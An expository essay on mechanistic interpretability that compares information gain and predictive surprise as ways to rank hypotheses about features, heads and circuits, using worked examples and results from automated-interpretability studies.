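# Information gain and predictive surprise as scores for hypotheses about neural network internals

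## Hypotheses about a model's internals and the quantities used to score them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers that pass between the network's parts and form hypotheses about internals, which are claims about what a part represents or computes that are precise enough to yield predictions. For example, a researcher might claim that a unit switches on at the names of cities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats every such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested whether it makes good predictions about the network's behavior. The paper criticizes the field for often presenting hypotheses as conclusions.

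Software agents now write hypotheses about a model's internals faster than people can check them, so someone has to choose which ones to check. Information theory offers two obvious ways to rank them. One measures how much a hypothesis reduces an observer's uncertainty about the model. The other measures how far its predictions depart from a baseline, which is the explanation or predictor the observer would use without the hypothesis. We don't yet know whether either ranking is sensible, and the answer depends largely on definitions that are easy to confuse.

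### One feature, one head, one circuit

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, that each layer updates. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that is on for some inputs and off for others. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations by combining a few of its many thousands of units.

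A hypothesis about one feature usually concerns when it fires. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes feature 24625 of the language model Qwen3-4b as a detector of English negative contractions ending in "n't". Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tested the feature on new sentences and found that it fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". These results suggest a narrower description, that the feature detects "can't". An observer can use either description to predict activations on new text. Both imply activation on "can't", so only the other contractions can distinguish them.

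A good hypothesis about when a feature fires is weak evidence about what will happen when someone amplifies the feature. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best matches a given concept, and compared their choices with features that experts had picked. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 at telling texts with the concept from texts without it, against 98.92 for the experts' features. Tan and colleagues then steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, to see whether its writing moved toward the concept. The best agent scored 31.47 on this test, against 57.75 for the experts' features.

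The next scale is the attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that formed a hypothesis about heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model. Suppose the prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. One can then ask the model where the final is, or where James thinks it is. The hypothesis was that the model uses separate heads to answer the two questions, with head 1 of layer 4 used for the one about James.

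An observer can use this hypothesis to predict that zeroing the layer-4 head will make the model lose James's belief but keep its own knowledge. Zeroing that head cut accuracy on the belief question from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the factual question fell only from 0.78 to 0.71. Zeroing three other heads lowered factual accuracy to 0.21 and raised belief accuracy to 1.00, and zeroing random heads changed little. An observer given only the vaguer hypothesis that the layer-4 head "matters for beliefs" would have had no reason to expect the opposite pattern from the other three.

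A circuit is a set of components together with the connections that carry information between them. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, uses the induction circuit as its example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that has picked up the repetition should continue with C. In a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and nothing else, two kinds of head do this together:

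1. A previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C now carries a trace of the first B.
2. An induction head, working at the second B, looks for a position with that trace, finds C, and makes C the likely next token.

From this an observer can predict outputs on fresh strings (X Q Z X Q should continue with Z) and that disabling the previous-token head will stop the copying, even with the induction head intact. Circuits in larger models are messier. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if the behavior degrades without it, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces the behavior. They report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behavior. An observer who relies on a circuit hypothesis should therefore state probabilities that allow for behavior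 the circuit doesn't explain.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the choice between feature, head and circuit as one more hypothesis, because the level at which a method returns tidy results may not be the level at which the model organizes the computation. They also separate claims that people tend to merge: that a part contains some information, that the model uses it, what operation the part performs with it, and how several parts depend on one another. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even ablating a part (switching it off) can mislead researchers about its role, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. These limits apply to any score, and a score computed from activations can only evaluate claims about activations.

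### Why the hypotheses need ranking

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HYVE, an automated proposer built to explain the components of an already located circuit one at a time. A language model inspects a component's activations, writes a hypothesis, designs an intervention to test it, runs the code and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If the result refutes it, the model proposes another that takes the failure into account, for up to three rounds.

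One of Khan and colleagues' test circuits outputs the running fraction of tokens that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent observed that one block's outputs differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and hypothesized that the block marks whether each token is "x". If so, copying the block's activation from the position of "x" to the position of "a" should make the model count "a" as an "x" and change the last output from 1/3 to 2/3. Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human raters judged between one and eight of the ten descriptions fully correct, depending on the language model behind the agent.

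Other agents produce several rival hypotheses about the same part. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one such system. For each hypothesis, the system writes twelve prompts on which the feature should fire and twelve matched prompts on which it should not. It then measures the activations, ranks the hypotheses on each of seven metrics and averages each hypothesis's ranks. For one feature, the initial label, which concerned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, came last of five, behind four versions that all mentioned informal French.

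The SAGE system of Han and colleagues starts with four explanations per feature. For the dictionary that Tan and colleagues searched, which covers one layer of one model, it would generate more than half a million explanations, each needing several rounds of tests. Choosing the best of four explanations for one feature is relatively easy, because all four make predictions about the same activations. Ranking a claim about a feature in one layer against a claim about a circuit elsewhere requires a common unit, and bits are an attractive candidate.

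### True, new, or worth testing next

People may want a score to measure whether a hypothesis is true, new, or worth testing next, and a hypothesis can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it is true but already known that zeroing every component will ruin the model's output, while the claim that a particular attention head tracks the phase of the moon would be new but is almost certainly false. Whether a hypothesis is worth testing depends on the observer's current beliefs and the available test. An observer who is already 99% sure has little to learn from another experiment, and even one who is evenly split learns nothing if the result would be the same whether or not the hypothesis is true.

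A hypothesis can be partly true. For example, the description "contractions in n't" is right about "can't" and wrong about "won't", so graded measures of predictive success are more useful than a verdict of true or false.

Current systems mix these aims. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade proposals for novelty, impact and testability. It graded the proposals as written, so none of the grades measures truth. They report the grades both separately and as an average, in which high novelty can offset poor testability. The metrics of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando mostly compare a hypothesis with measured activations, which comes closer to measuring truth but doesn't account for whether anyone already knew the answer.

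### Five quantities, with a coin

The information-theoretic scores are calculated from five quantities, all of which take probabilities as input. A hypothesis such as "the feature fires on 'can't'" contains no probabilities, so an observer has to derive them from it. The observer is the person, program or language model that makes predictions or holds beliefs. Logarithms are to base 2, so the unit is the bit. The examples use a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

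*Surprisal* measures how improbable a single outcome was:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has a surprisal of 1 bit whichever way it lands. If a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. Surprisal depends only on an outcome's probability, not its meaning, so every sequence of twenty fair flips has a surprisal of 20 bits, whether or not it has a pattern.

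*Entropy* is the average surprisal, and so measures how uncertain the observer is before the outcome:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the bent coin 0.47.

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average number of extra bits an observer pays for predicting with distribution Q when P is true:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Mistaking the bent coin for a fair one adds an average of 0.53 bits of surprise per flip, while mistaking a fair coin for the bent one adds 0.74. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so any score that uses it has to specify which one is treated as true.

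*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X left once Y is known. For example, suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, and one is drawn at random and flipped. The flip has an entropy of 1 bit for an observer who doesn't know which coin was drawn and 0.47 bits for one who does, so the mutual information between coin and flip is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the flip also removes an average of 0.53 bits of uncertainty about which coin was drawn.

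The *log score* grades a predictor by the probability q it gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂ q(x)

Its value is zero at best and otherwise negative. It is surprisal with the sign reversed, but it serves to compare predictors on the same outcomes. Over many flips of the bent coin, an observer who gives heads 90% averages −0.47. One who gives heads 50% averages −1.00, and one who gives heads 99% averages −0.68. An observer who is certain of heads scores minus infinity at the first tails. The average always works out as

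average log score = −H(P) − D(P‖Q)

where P is the true distribution and Q the observer's. The entropy term is the same for everybody, and the KL divergence is zero only when Q equals P. No observer can therefore improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities.

The candidate scores apply these quantities to different pairs of distributions. *Information gain* is the average log score of predictions that use the hypothesis, minus the baseline's average log score. *Predictive surprise* is the divergence between the hypothesis's predictions and the baseline's, measured before anyone checks which is right. *Expected information gain* is the mutual information between the truth of the hypothesis and the result of a planned test. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between an observer's beliefs after and before one particular result. Barez and colleagues give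 the formulas for entropy, mutual information and KL divergence, and caution that such quantities do not by themselves establish a causal mechanism. That caution applies to all of these scores.

### A feature with three correct explanations

In this invented example, a feature in a language model fires on 2% of tokens. Three agents examine it and return one explanation each: "English text", "legal text" and "case citations" (references to earlier court decisions). Each explanation comes with two accurate firing rates, one for the tokens it covers and one for all other tokens.

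| Explanation | Share of tokens covered | Firing rate inside | Firing rate outside | Firings inside, per million tokens | Firings outside, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 95% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 19,950 | 50 |
| Legal text | 10% | 18% | 0.22% | 18,000 | 1,980 |
| Case citations | 1.5% | 90% | 0.66% | 13,500 | 6,501 |

In every row, the firings total about 20,000 per million tokens, which is the 2% base rate that an observer would know without any explanation. The explanation "English text" covers almost every firing, but an English token has only about a one in fifty chance of activating the feature. An observer who expects the feature to fire on case citations will be right nine times in ten, but will miss the roughly one third of firings that happen elsewhere. A reviewer who checked only whether each explanation is correct would rank all three equally.

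## Information gain as improved prediction of the model's behavior

Information gain ranks the three explanations by how much they help an observer predict when the feature will fire. Over n cases, the average improvement in log score is

G = (1/n) Σ [log₂ q_H(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log₂ q_B(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Each xᵢ is an input, such as a token in its context, and yᵢ is what the network did with it, such as whether the feature fired. The observer assigns yᵢ probability q_H when given the hypothesis and q_B when given only the baseline. The proposer of the hypothesis must never have seen these cases, since otherwise it could score well by listing its own examples. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined delphi, an open-source program that writes and scores explanations of features, and found that for every feature, the model that wrote the explanation had already been given ten of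 the 50 test examples.

### Three gains from a 2% base rate

In the running example, the baseline observer gives every token a 2% chance of activating the feature. The average log score is then minus the entropy of a 2% event:

H(0.02) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.141 bits per token

No explanation can gain more than 0.141 bits, because a perfect predictor has a log score of zero. With "case citations", every token falls into one of four groups:

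| Token | Share of all tokens | Probability with the explanation | Probability with the baseline | Change in log score | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, feature fires | 1.35% | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.49 | +0.0741 |
| Citation, feature silent | 0.15% | 0.10 | 0.98 | −3.29 | −0.0049 |
| Other text, feature fires | 0.65% | 0.0066 | 0.02 | −1.60 | −0.0104 |
| Other text, feature silent | 97.85% | 0.9934 | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.0192 |

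The contributions add up to 0.078 bits per token. About a quarter of that comes from the last row, which covers tokens with no firing, where the explanation makes the observer only slightly more confident that there will be none. A third of firings occur outside citations, and on these the explanation makes the observer's predictions worse.

When the firing rates are accurate, we can get the same number more quickly by averaging the entropies inside and outside the covered tokens, weighted by each group's share of the tokens, and subtracting the result from 0.141.

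| Explanation | Entropy inside | Entropy outside | Average remaining entropy | Gain in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.1470 | 0.0114 | 0.95 × 0.1470 + 0.05 × 0.0114 = 0.1402 | 0.001 |
| Legal text | 0.6801 | 0.0226 | 0.10 × 0.6801 + 0.90 × 0.0226 = 0.0883 | 0.053 |
| Case citations | 0.4690 | 0.0573 | 0.015 × 0.4690 + 0.985 × 0.0573 = 0.0635 | 0.078 |

The explanation "English text" removes less than 1% of the observer's uncertainty, "legal text" removes a little over a third, and "case citations" removes a little over half. Ranking the explanations by how many firings they cover would reverse this order.

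### When the gain equals mutual information, and when it is negative

The shorter route works because the observer's probabilities match the true rates. To see what happens when they don't, let C be the label that an explanation puts on a token (covered or not covered), let Y be whether the feature fires, and let the baseline use one probability for every token. Then

G = I(C;Y) + D(P(Y)‖q_B) − average over C of D(P(Y|C)‖q_H(·|C))

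If both KL divergences are zero, the gain is the mutual information between the label and the firing. The first divergence is the baseline's error. It inflates the gain because any hypothesis looks more informative when compared with a predictor that has the wrong base rate. The second divergence is the observer's error when using the hypothesis. If it is large enough, the gain is negative, which mutual information can never be.

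The invented explanations included firing rates, but real ones rarely do, so even a true explanation can easily make an observer's predictions worse. Suppose an observer assumes the feature fires on 90% of the tokens each explanation covers, and still has the right rates for the other tokens. The gain for "case citations" remains 0.078 bits, but it falls to −0.154 bits for "legal text" and −2.95 bits for "English text". The observer would have predicted better by ignoring those two explanations.

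*PrimeX* (2025) reports the same effect in a study of people's opinions rather than neural networks. A language model predicts a person's answers to survey questions with and without that person's explanation of an earlier answer. The explanation's utility is the average gain in the log probability of the person's real answers. The paper notes that this gain "can be and often is negative", because some explanations make the model assign less probability to those answers.

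### From a sentence to a probability

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used the language model GPT-4 both to write explanations and to turn them into predictions. They applied it to the neurons (individual units) of the much smaller GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads passages together with one neuron's activations and writes a short explanation.
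2. GPT-4 then simulates the neuron. Given the explanation and a set of passages, it predicts how strongly the neuron activates at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations, over all tokens pooled together.

Correlation does not measure information gain in bits. Chen points out that it stays the same if one multiplies every prediction by a positive constant or adds a constant to all of them. A simulator that predicts double the true activation everywhere would therefore get a perfect correlation score, but it would do badly on a log score, which depends on the actual probabilities.

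Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treated the task as classification because a sparse feature is off almost everywhere, so whether it is on accounts for most of its variation. In *detection*, a language model reads an explanation and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether the marks are on the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the probabilities the model gives its answers to measure its certainty, and those probabilities can serve as q_H.

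They need one correction first. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages where it fires and 100 where it doesn't, which makes the base rate 50%. An observer must rescale the model's odds to the real base rate before computing bits per token. (The choice of non-firing passages also matters, since an easy set flatters broad explanations.)

Another of their scores, *surprisal scoring*, closely resembles information gain, but it measures how well a language model predicts the text rather than the network's response to the text. It takes the log probability that the language model gives to a passage after reading the explanation, and subtracts the log probability it gives after reading a fixed dummy explanation. The difference should be larger for passages on which the feature fires. Surprisal scoring had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, much lower than the simpler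 scores of fuzzing (0.69), simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

These methods are still in use. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando include detection, fuzzing and surprisal among their seven metrics. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applies a simulator score to features, whole activation vectors and the differences between activations on paired inputs. Other scores don't involve prediction. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) count how often a language model judges that a new explanation agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because the Neuronpedia explanations are themselves guesses from examples.

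A high score on any of these tests means little unless we know how well a predictor could do without the explanation. Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In most of the passages where the feature fires, the strongest activation is on the center token, because the program cut the passage around it. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the center token is marked, using reconstructed marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing and non-firing passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. There was no sign that the language models relied on the center mark, though very few items could have revealed it. The scores were still uninformative, because a rule that ignores the explanation can beat them.

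Chen then cut new passages at random positions. On these, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given explanations shuffled between features. Chen recommends reporting every score beside that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. Information gain includes this comparison if q_B is such a rule.

Researchers who study models' explanations of their own answers already measure a difference of this kind. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduced *normalized simulatability gain*, a metric in which a second model predicts how the first will answer a related question. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a version in which the second model predicts once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The second model gives a single answer each time, so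 a lucky guess counts as much as a confident correct prediction. If it gave probabilities instead, the gain could be measured in bits.

### An interpreter that sees only the hypothesis

The fullest version of the procedure comes from the natural sciences. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MechHypoBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks. For each task, Xie and colleagues took a mechanism from a published paper, expressed it numerically and used it to generate responses under the conditions recorded in a real, unrelated dataset. An AI agent analyzes part of the resulting data and writes a hypothesis in ordinary prose. The researchers then test the hypothesis on withheld comparisons between two conditions that differ in exactly one respect. In one example, a chemist changes the concentration of a reactant but keeps the catalyst, its pretreatment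 and the stage of the reaction the same.

A separate language model, which Xie and colleagues call the interpreter, answers these questions instead of the agent. It reads the hypothesis and a description of each comparison, and gives probabilities that the response will decrease, stay the same or increase. The interpreter is the same for every agent and never receives the data.

Xie and colleagues explain that an agent answering for itself could draw on observations or analyses it had left out of its hypothesis, and the hypothesis would get credit for them. Showing the interpreter the data in the baseline condition too wouldn't help, because a capable interpreter might work out the mechanism, and then even a perfect hypothesis would add nothing. For a hypothesis about a language model's internals, the equivalent precaution is not to show the interpreter the activations and outputs that the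 proposer looked at.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which the interpreter's most probable answer was right, and the gain in log score over an empty hypothesis. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in machine learning, one unit of gain is 1.44 bits.

| Hypothesis given to the interpreter | Correct, easy tasks | Gain, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks | Gain, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
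| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 1.77 | 97.5% | 1.87 |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 1.48 | 82.9% | 1.46 |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 1.01 | 49.3% | 0.62 |
| Empty | 16.7% | 0 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Mismatched | 38.1% | −0.98 | 39.9% | −1.14 |

The interpreter was right more than twice as often with a mismatched hypothesis as with none, but the gain was negative because the log score penalizes confident errors heavily and a wrong hypothesis makes them more likely. The opposite can also happen. On 20 hard tasks, a system called AutoDiscovery got fewer directions right than GPT-5.6 Sol (27.1% against 35.8%), but the interpreter gave more probability to the true answers when it used AutoDiscovery's hypotheses.

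The gains in the table look better than they should because the empty hypothesis is a poor baseline. An interpreter that gave each direction a probability of one third would have a log loss (the average log score with its sign reversed) of 1.10. The loss was about 2 with the empty hypothesis and 1.385 with GPT-5.6 Sol's hypotheses on hard tasks, so those hypotheses had a negative gain relative to uniform guessing.

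None of these mechanisms comes from a neural network, but the procedure should carry over. Getting the right answers also becomes easier, because someone studying a language model can run the model, whereas Xie and colleagues had to build a generating mechanism.

### The same hypothesis for different observers

Suppose an observer recognizes only half of all case citations, and knows the feature's firing rate on the tokens it recognizes and on the rest. The gain from "case citations" drops from 0.078 bits to 0.036, which is less than the 0.053 bits from "legal text". The ranking of the two hypotheses reverses even though the feature and the sentences are the same.

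Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a general theory of this dependence. Their example is an encrypted message. By Shannon's definition, the encrypted text contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader who can't break the code, it contains practically none. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

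H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The symbol ∅ means the predictor receives no side information. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it adds a great deal of usable information for a reader limited to plain text. Similarly, rewriting a hypothesis in clearer words can raise its gain without changing what it claims.

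In one example from *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the fitted equation of a simple statistical model, y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. The language model correctly predicted an output from given inputs, but failed when asked which input would produce a given output, even though the equation contained everything needed to answer. The researchers suggest that a decision tree, which displays its predicted values directly, would have made the second question easier.

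Usable information can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to always let the observer ignore the side information, and the definition uses the best predictor in V. Information gain can be negative, because it scores one particular observer, who may trust a bad hypothesis. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stays closer to the theory by training one predictor with explanations and another without them, on the same training set, and comparing how well they reproduce a model's outputs. A trained predictor can learn that "legal text" means 18% and not 90%, but the experimenter has to supply plenty of labeled data and train two predictors.

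A very capable observer creates the opposite problem, because it may not need the hypothesis to predict the model's behavior. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models acting as simulators can bypass explanations. Chen found that a small network trained to predict a feature's activations from passages alone reached 83% of the score of the same network trained with explanations. How well people can use an explanation is a separate question, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users as well as language models. Reports of information gain therefore need to specify the observer.

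### Ordinary inputs and interventions

So far y has mostly been a feature's activation on ordinary text. The formula also applies when y is the network's output after an experimenter changes something inside it, for instance by switching off a component. A hypothesis can have a high gain for one kind of y and none for the other.

OpenAI's page on *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. An observer would predict the same activations either way, so the two hypotheses have identical gains on ordinary text. If the experimenter switches the neuron off, one hypothesis predicts missing capitals and the other predicts mistakes in counting. (Some pairs of mechanisms behave alike even under the interventions that researchers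 can perform.)

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) ran both kinds of test on GPT-4's explanations from Bills and colleagues. The observational test checked whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation. The intervention test checked whether the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

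Paulo and colleagues found features with the opposite profile. One feature of the language model Gemma 2 9b has no simple description in terms of the text it fires on, and its detection score was only 0.6. When they activated it, the model wrote words to do with reputation. To grade such descriptions they used *intervention scoring*, in which a language model reads text generated with and without the intervention:

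S = average log p(z | text with the intervention) − average log p(z | text without it)

Here z is the description, and the score S measures how well one can guess z from the text. By Bayes' rule, log p(z|text) − log p(z) equals log p(text|z) − log p(text), and log p(z) cancels out of S. For a language model with consistent probabilities, S therefore also measures how much more the description helps predict the altered text than the unaltered text.

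A strong enough intervention makes any description score well, because a model that can only repeat one word is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's altered and unaltered predictions. Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Averaging the two would hide the features that do well on only one, so it is better to report the two gains separately.

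### Is a better predictor a better explanation?

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* traces the idea to a research program of the US defense agency DARPA, which defined simulatability as a user's ability to predict a model's behavior from its explanation. A good reason to test hypotheses this way is that one that improves nobody's predictions about anything has no testable content. Prediction also helps show whether a fluent explanation is informative. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that a language model predicted another model's answers substantially better from explanations that filled a fixed template with the most influential sentence, and concluded that a fluent explanation does not necessarily help with prediction.

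A hypothesis can also improve prediction by naming something that only correlates with what the feature detects. If the feature in the running example really detects citations, "legal text" still gains two thirds as many bits as the correct hypothesis, because citations occur in legal text. On other kinds of text the correlation might vanish. OpenAI warns that even its high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to test them. Held-out cases don't protect against this if they come from the same source as the old ones. Testing on deliberately different text protects against it, as does testing predictions about interventions.

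A more basic objection is that the gain counts all bits equally, whether they concern a comma or a dangerous behavior. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and described most of these neurons as "not very interesting". The gain undervalues rare behaviors most. Suppose that at one token in 10,000 a model begins to write a deliberate security flaw into a program. A hypothesis that predicted every flaw perfectly could gain no more than the entropy of that event, which is about 0.0015 bits per token, or about one-fiftieth of what the "case citations" hypothesis gains.

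One reply is to make the gain a weighted average, with larger weights on the cases that matter. The weights may depend on the input but not on the outcome, because otherwise the score would no longer reward honest probabilities. For example, if flaws counted a thousand times as much as other outcomes, an observer who believed that the chance of a flaw was 0.01% would get the best expected score by reporting 9%.

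The other reply is to restrict the behavior that the observer has to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) judges explanations by whether they help an outside observer predict a model, and suggests that an auditor may want to know when the model will comply, refuse or misbehave. In its example, a model outputs the explanation that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, the auditor can use it to predict where the model will refuse too much and where too little. If the auditor scores only predictions of refusals, a hypothesis that only helps predict commas gets no credit.

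I think restriction is the better reply, but it changes what counts as a discovery. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to code that handles passwords, and all security flaws begin in that code, at one in ten of its tokens. Restricting the test to password code raises the largest possible gain from 0.0015 to 0.47 bits per token. But the hypothesis that flaws occur only in password code would score about two thirds of the available bits on all text and scores zero on the restricted test, because the restricted baseline already includes the 10% rate. Someone also has to name the behavior in advance, so a hypothesis about a danger that nobody has listed gets no extra weight.

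## Predictive surprise as departure from a baseline explanation

An observer can't compute information gain without knowing what the network did. Predictive surprise requires only a set of inputs and two sets of predictions:

S = (1/n) Σ D( q_H(·|xᵢ) ‖ q_B(·|xᵢ) )

For each input, the observer predicts the network's behavior once with the hypothesis and once with the baseline, then calculates the KL divergence between the two predictions. The calculation uses no experimental results, so a laboratory with half a million untested explanations could score them all by having a language model make the predictions, without running the network under study on any of the inputs.

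In the running example, "case citations" moves the observer's 2% baseline to 90% on citations and 0.66% on other tokens. On a citation the divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.98) ≈ 4.61 bits

and on any other token it is about 0.009 bits. Citations make up 1.5% of tokens, so the average is 0.078 bits per token. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the citations, which tells the observer where the hypothesis and the baseline disagree and so where to look first.

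### How surprise is related to gain

The score of 0.078 bits is also the information gain of "case citations". To see why, let p be the network's true behavior, here the firing rate among tokens that get the same predictions. As with the bent coin, the expected log score of any predictor q is −H(p) − D(p‖q). Subtracting the baseline's expected score from the hypothesis's gives

G = [−H(p) − D(p‖q_H)] − [−H(p) − D(p‖q_B)] = D(p‖q_B) − D(p‖q_H)

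averaged over inputs. The entropy cancels, so the gain depends only on how far each predictor is from the truth. If the hypothesis is exactly right, q_H equals p. The last term is then zero, and the gain equals the predictive surprise. If the baseline is exactly right, the gain is −D(q_B‖q_H), which is never positive.

An observer can calculate both numbers before any test. For "case citations", an observer who adopts the hypothesis gains D(q_H‖q_B) = 0.078 bits if it is true and loses D(q_B‖q_H) = 0.059 bits if the baseline is right.

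### A bold hypothesis that is false

Suppose a fourth agent returns the explanation "fires on numerals", and numerals also make up 1.5% of tokens. The agent predicts the same firing rates as before, 90% on numerals and 0.66% elsewhere. These predictions differ from those of "case citations" only in which tokens they apply to, so the predictive surprise is again 0.078 bits.

In fact the feature fires on 2% of numerals and 2% of everything else. The gain is then

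| Token | Share of all tokens | Probability with the hypothesis | Probability with the baseline | Change in log score | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral, feature fires | 0.03% | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.49 | +0.0016 |
| Numeral, feature silent | 1.47% | 0.10 | 0.98 | −3.29 | −0.0484 |
| Other text, feature fires | 1.97% | 0.0066 | 0.02 | −1.60 | −0.0315 |
| Other text, feature silent | 96.53% | 0.9934 | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.0189 |

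or about −0.06 bits per token. Most of the loss comes from numerals on which the observer expected the feature to fire and it didn't. The mismatched hypotheses in the MechHypoBench experiments had the same effect.

Overconfidence can turn the ranking upside down, as it does for the earlier observer who assumed a 90% firing rate for every explanation:

| Explanation | Predictive surprise | Information gain |
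|---|---|---|
| English text | 4.38 | −2.95 |
| Legal text | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Case citations | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The most surprising explanation is now the most harmful one. This particular mistake is easy to catch without an experiment. A 90% rate on English text implies that the feature fires on about 86% of all tokens, and the observer already knows that it fires on only 2%. If a hypothesis's predictions average out to the correct base rate, its surprise can't exceed the feature's entropy of 0.141 bits. But checking the base rate doesn't rule out "fires on numerals", because that hypothesis's predictions do average out to 2%.

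Predictive surprise therefore ranks hypotheses by how much an observer's predictions would improve if each hypothesis were true. It can't rank them by truth, because the formula doesn't include what the network does. A proposer rewarded for surprise alone would do best by making confident claims at random.

### Multiplying by the probability of truth

An obvious repair is to multiply the surprise, S, by π, the probability that the hypothesis is true. This makes sense if someone will check the hypothesis before anyone relies on it. With probability π the check succeeds and the observer gains S. Otherwise the observer keeps the baseline and gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore πS, before subtracting the effort of checking.

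The product is too generous to a hypothesis that observers will use unchecked. If the baseline is right whenever the hypothesis is wrong, the expected gain is

πS − (1 − π) D(q_B‖q_H)

For "fires on numerals" at a probability of 10%, πS is +0.008 bits, but the expected gain from adopting the claim is −0.046. The expected gain only becomes positive when the probability passes 43%. (A careful observer would instead mix the two sets of predictions in proportion to their probabilities, which avoids the expected loss.)

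Small errors in π can also decide the ranking when π is small, because surprise can be very large for claims that are almost certainly false. Suppose a language model supplies π and never goes below 2%, even for absurd claims. The overconfident reading of "English text" then scores 0.02 × 4.38 = 0.088, which is higher than the 0.070 that "case citations" scores at a probability of 90%.

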